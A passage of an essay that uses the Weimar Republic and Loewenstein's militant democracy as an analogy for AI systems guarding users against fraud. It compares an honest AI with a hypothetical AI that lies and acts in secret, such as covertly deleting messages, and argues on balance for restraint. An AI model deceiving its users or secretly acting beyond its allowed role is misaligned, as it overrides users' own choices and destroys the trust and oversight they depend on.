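Loewenstein's best evidence that restrained defenders lose is the Weimar Republic, which in his words "foundered on its own concepts of constitutional legality". The republic let the Nazis campaign for parliament, sit in it and paralyse it, all within the law. A determined opponent who knows exactly what the defender will never do can plan around that limit.

But his account of Weimar also includes many restrictions that nobody enforced. The republic passed a law to protect itself in 1922, but Bavaria defied it and hostile judges weakened it. It banned political uniforms in 1932, but the ban lasted less than two months, and the national government could not enforce it because enforcement depended on state governments run by different parties. The republic's scruples were only part of the problem, since many officials and judges did not want to defend it.

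The Weimar Republic also had an emergency power that was too strong. Article 48 of its constitution let the president suspend basic rights. In February 1933, within a month of becoming chancellor, Hitler persuaded the president to use it, and the Nazis locked up their opponents. Whoever takes control of a protector also gets its powers. A fraudster who hijacks an AI that can only warn and briefly delay can do little more than give the user bad advice, but one who hijacks an AI that can secretly delete messages can cut the user off from everyone who might help.

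The argument from trust is that people listen to a protector they know will not deceive them. Suppose an honest AI stops 80% of frauds when its user heeds it, and an AI willing to lie and act in secret stops 95%. If 90% of users keep heeding the honest AI, it stops 72% of frauds. If some users discover the other AI's methods and only 70% still heed it, it stops 66.5%. The deceptive AI stops more frauds only if more than about 76% of its users still heed it. Nobody has measured these rates over several years, so the argument for restraint is plausible but unproven. In the conspiracy experiments, exposed lies left people believing less than before, which at least suggests that being caught lying would seriously weaken an AI's influence.

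Trust is most valuable when protector and user will deal with each other many times, and least valuable when a single defeat is final. Having played fair does not help a democracy once the voters' choice has abolished it, and a user who loses their life savings in one call gets little comfort from five years of honest warnings. This is another reason to value collective measures such as requiring banks to refund fraud victims. With a refund, one successful fraud is no longer ruinous, so the AI can keep its promises even if doing so occasionally lets a fraud succeed. Nobody can offer a similar refund in case B.
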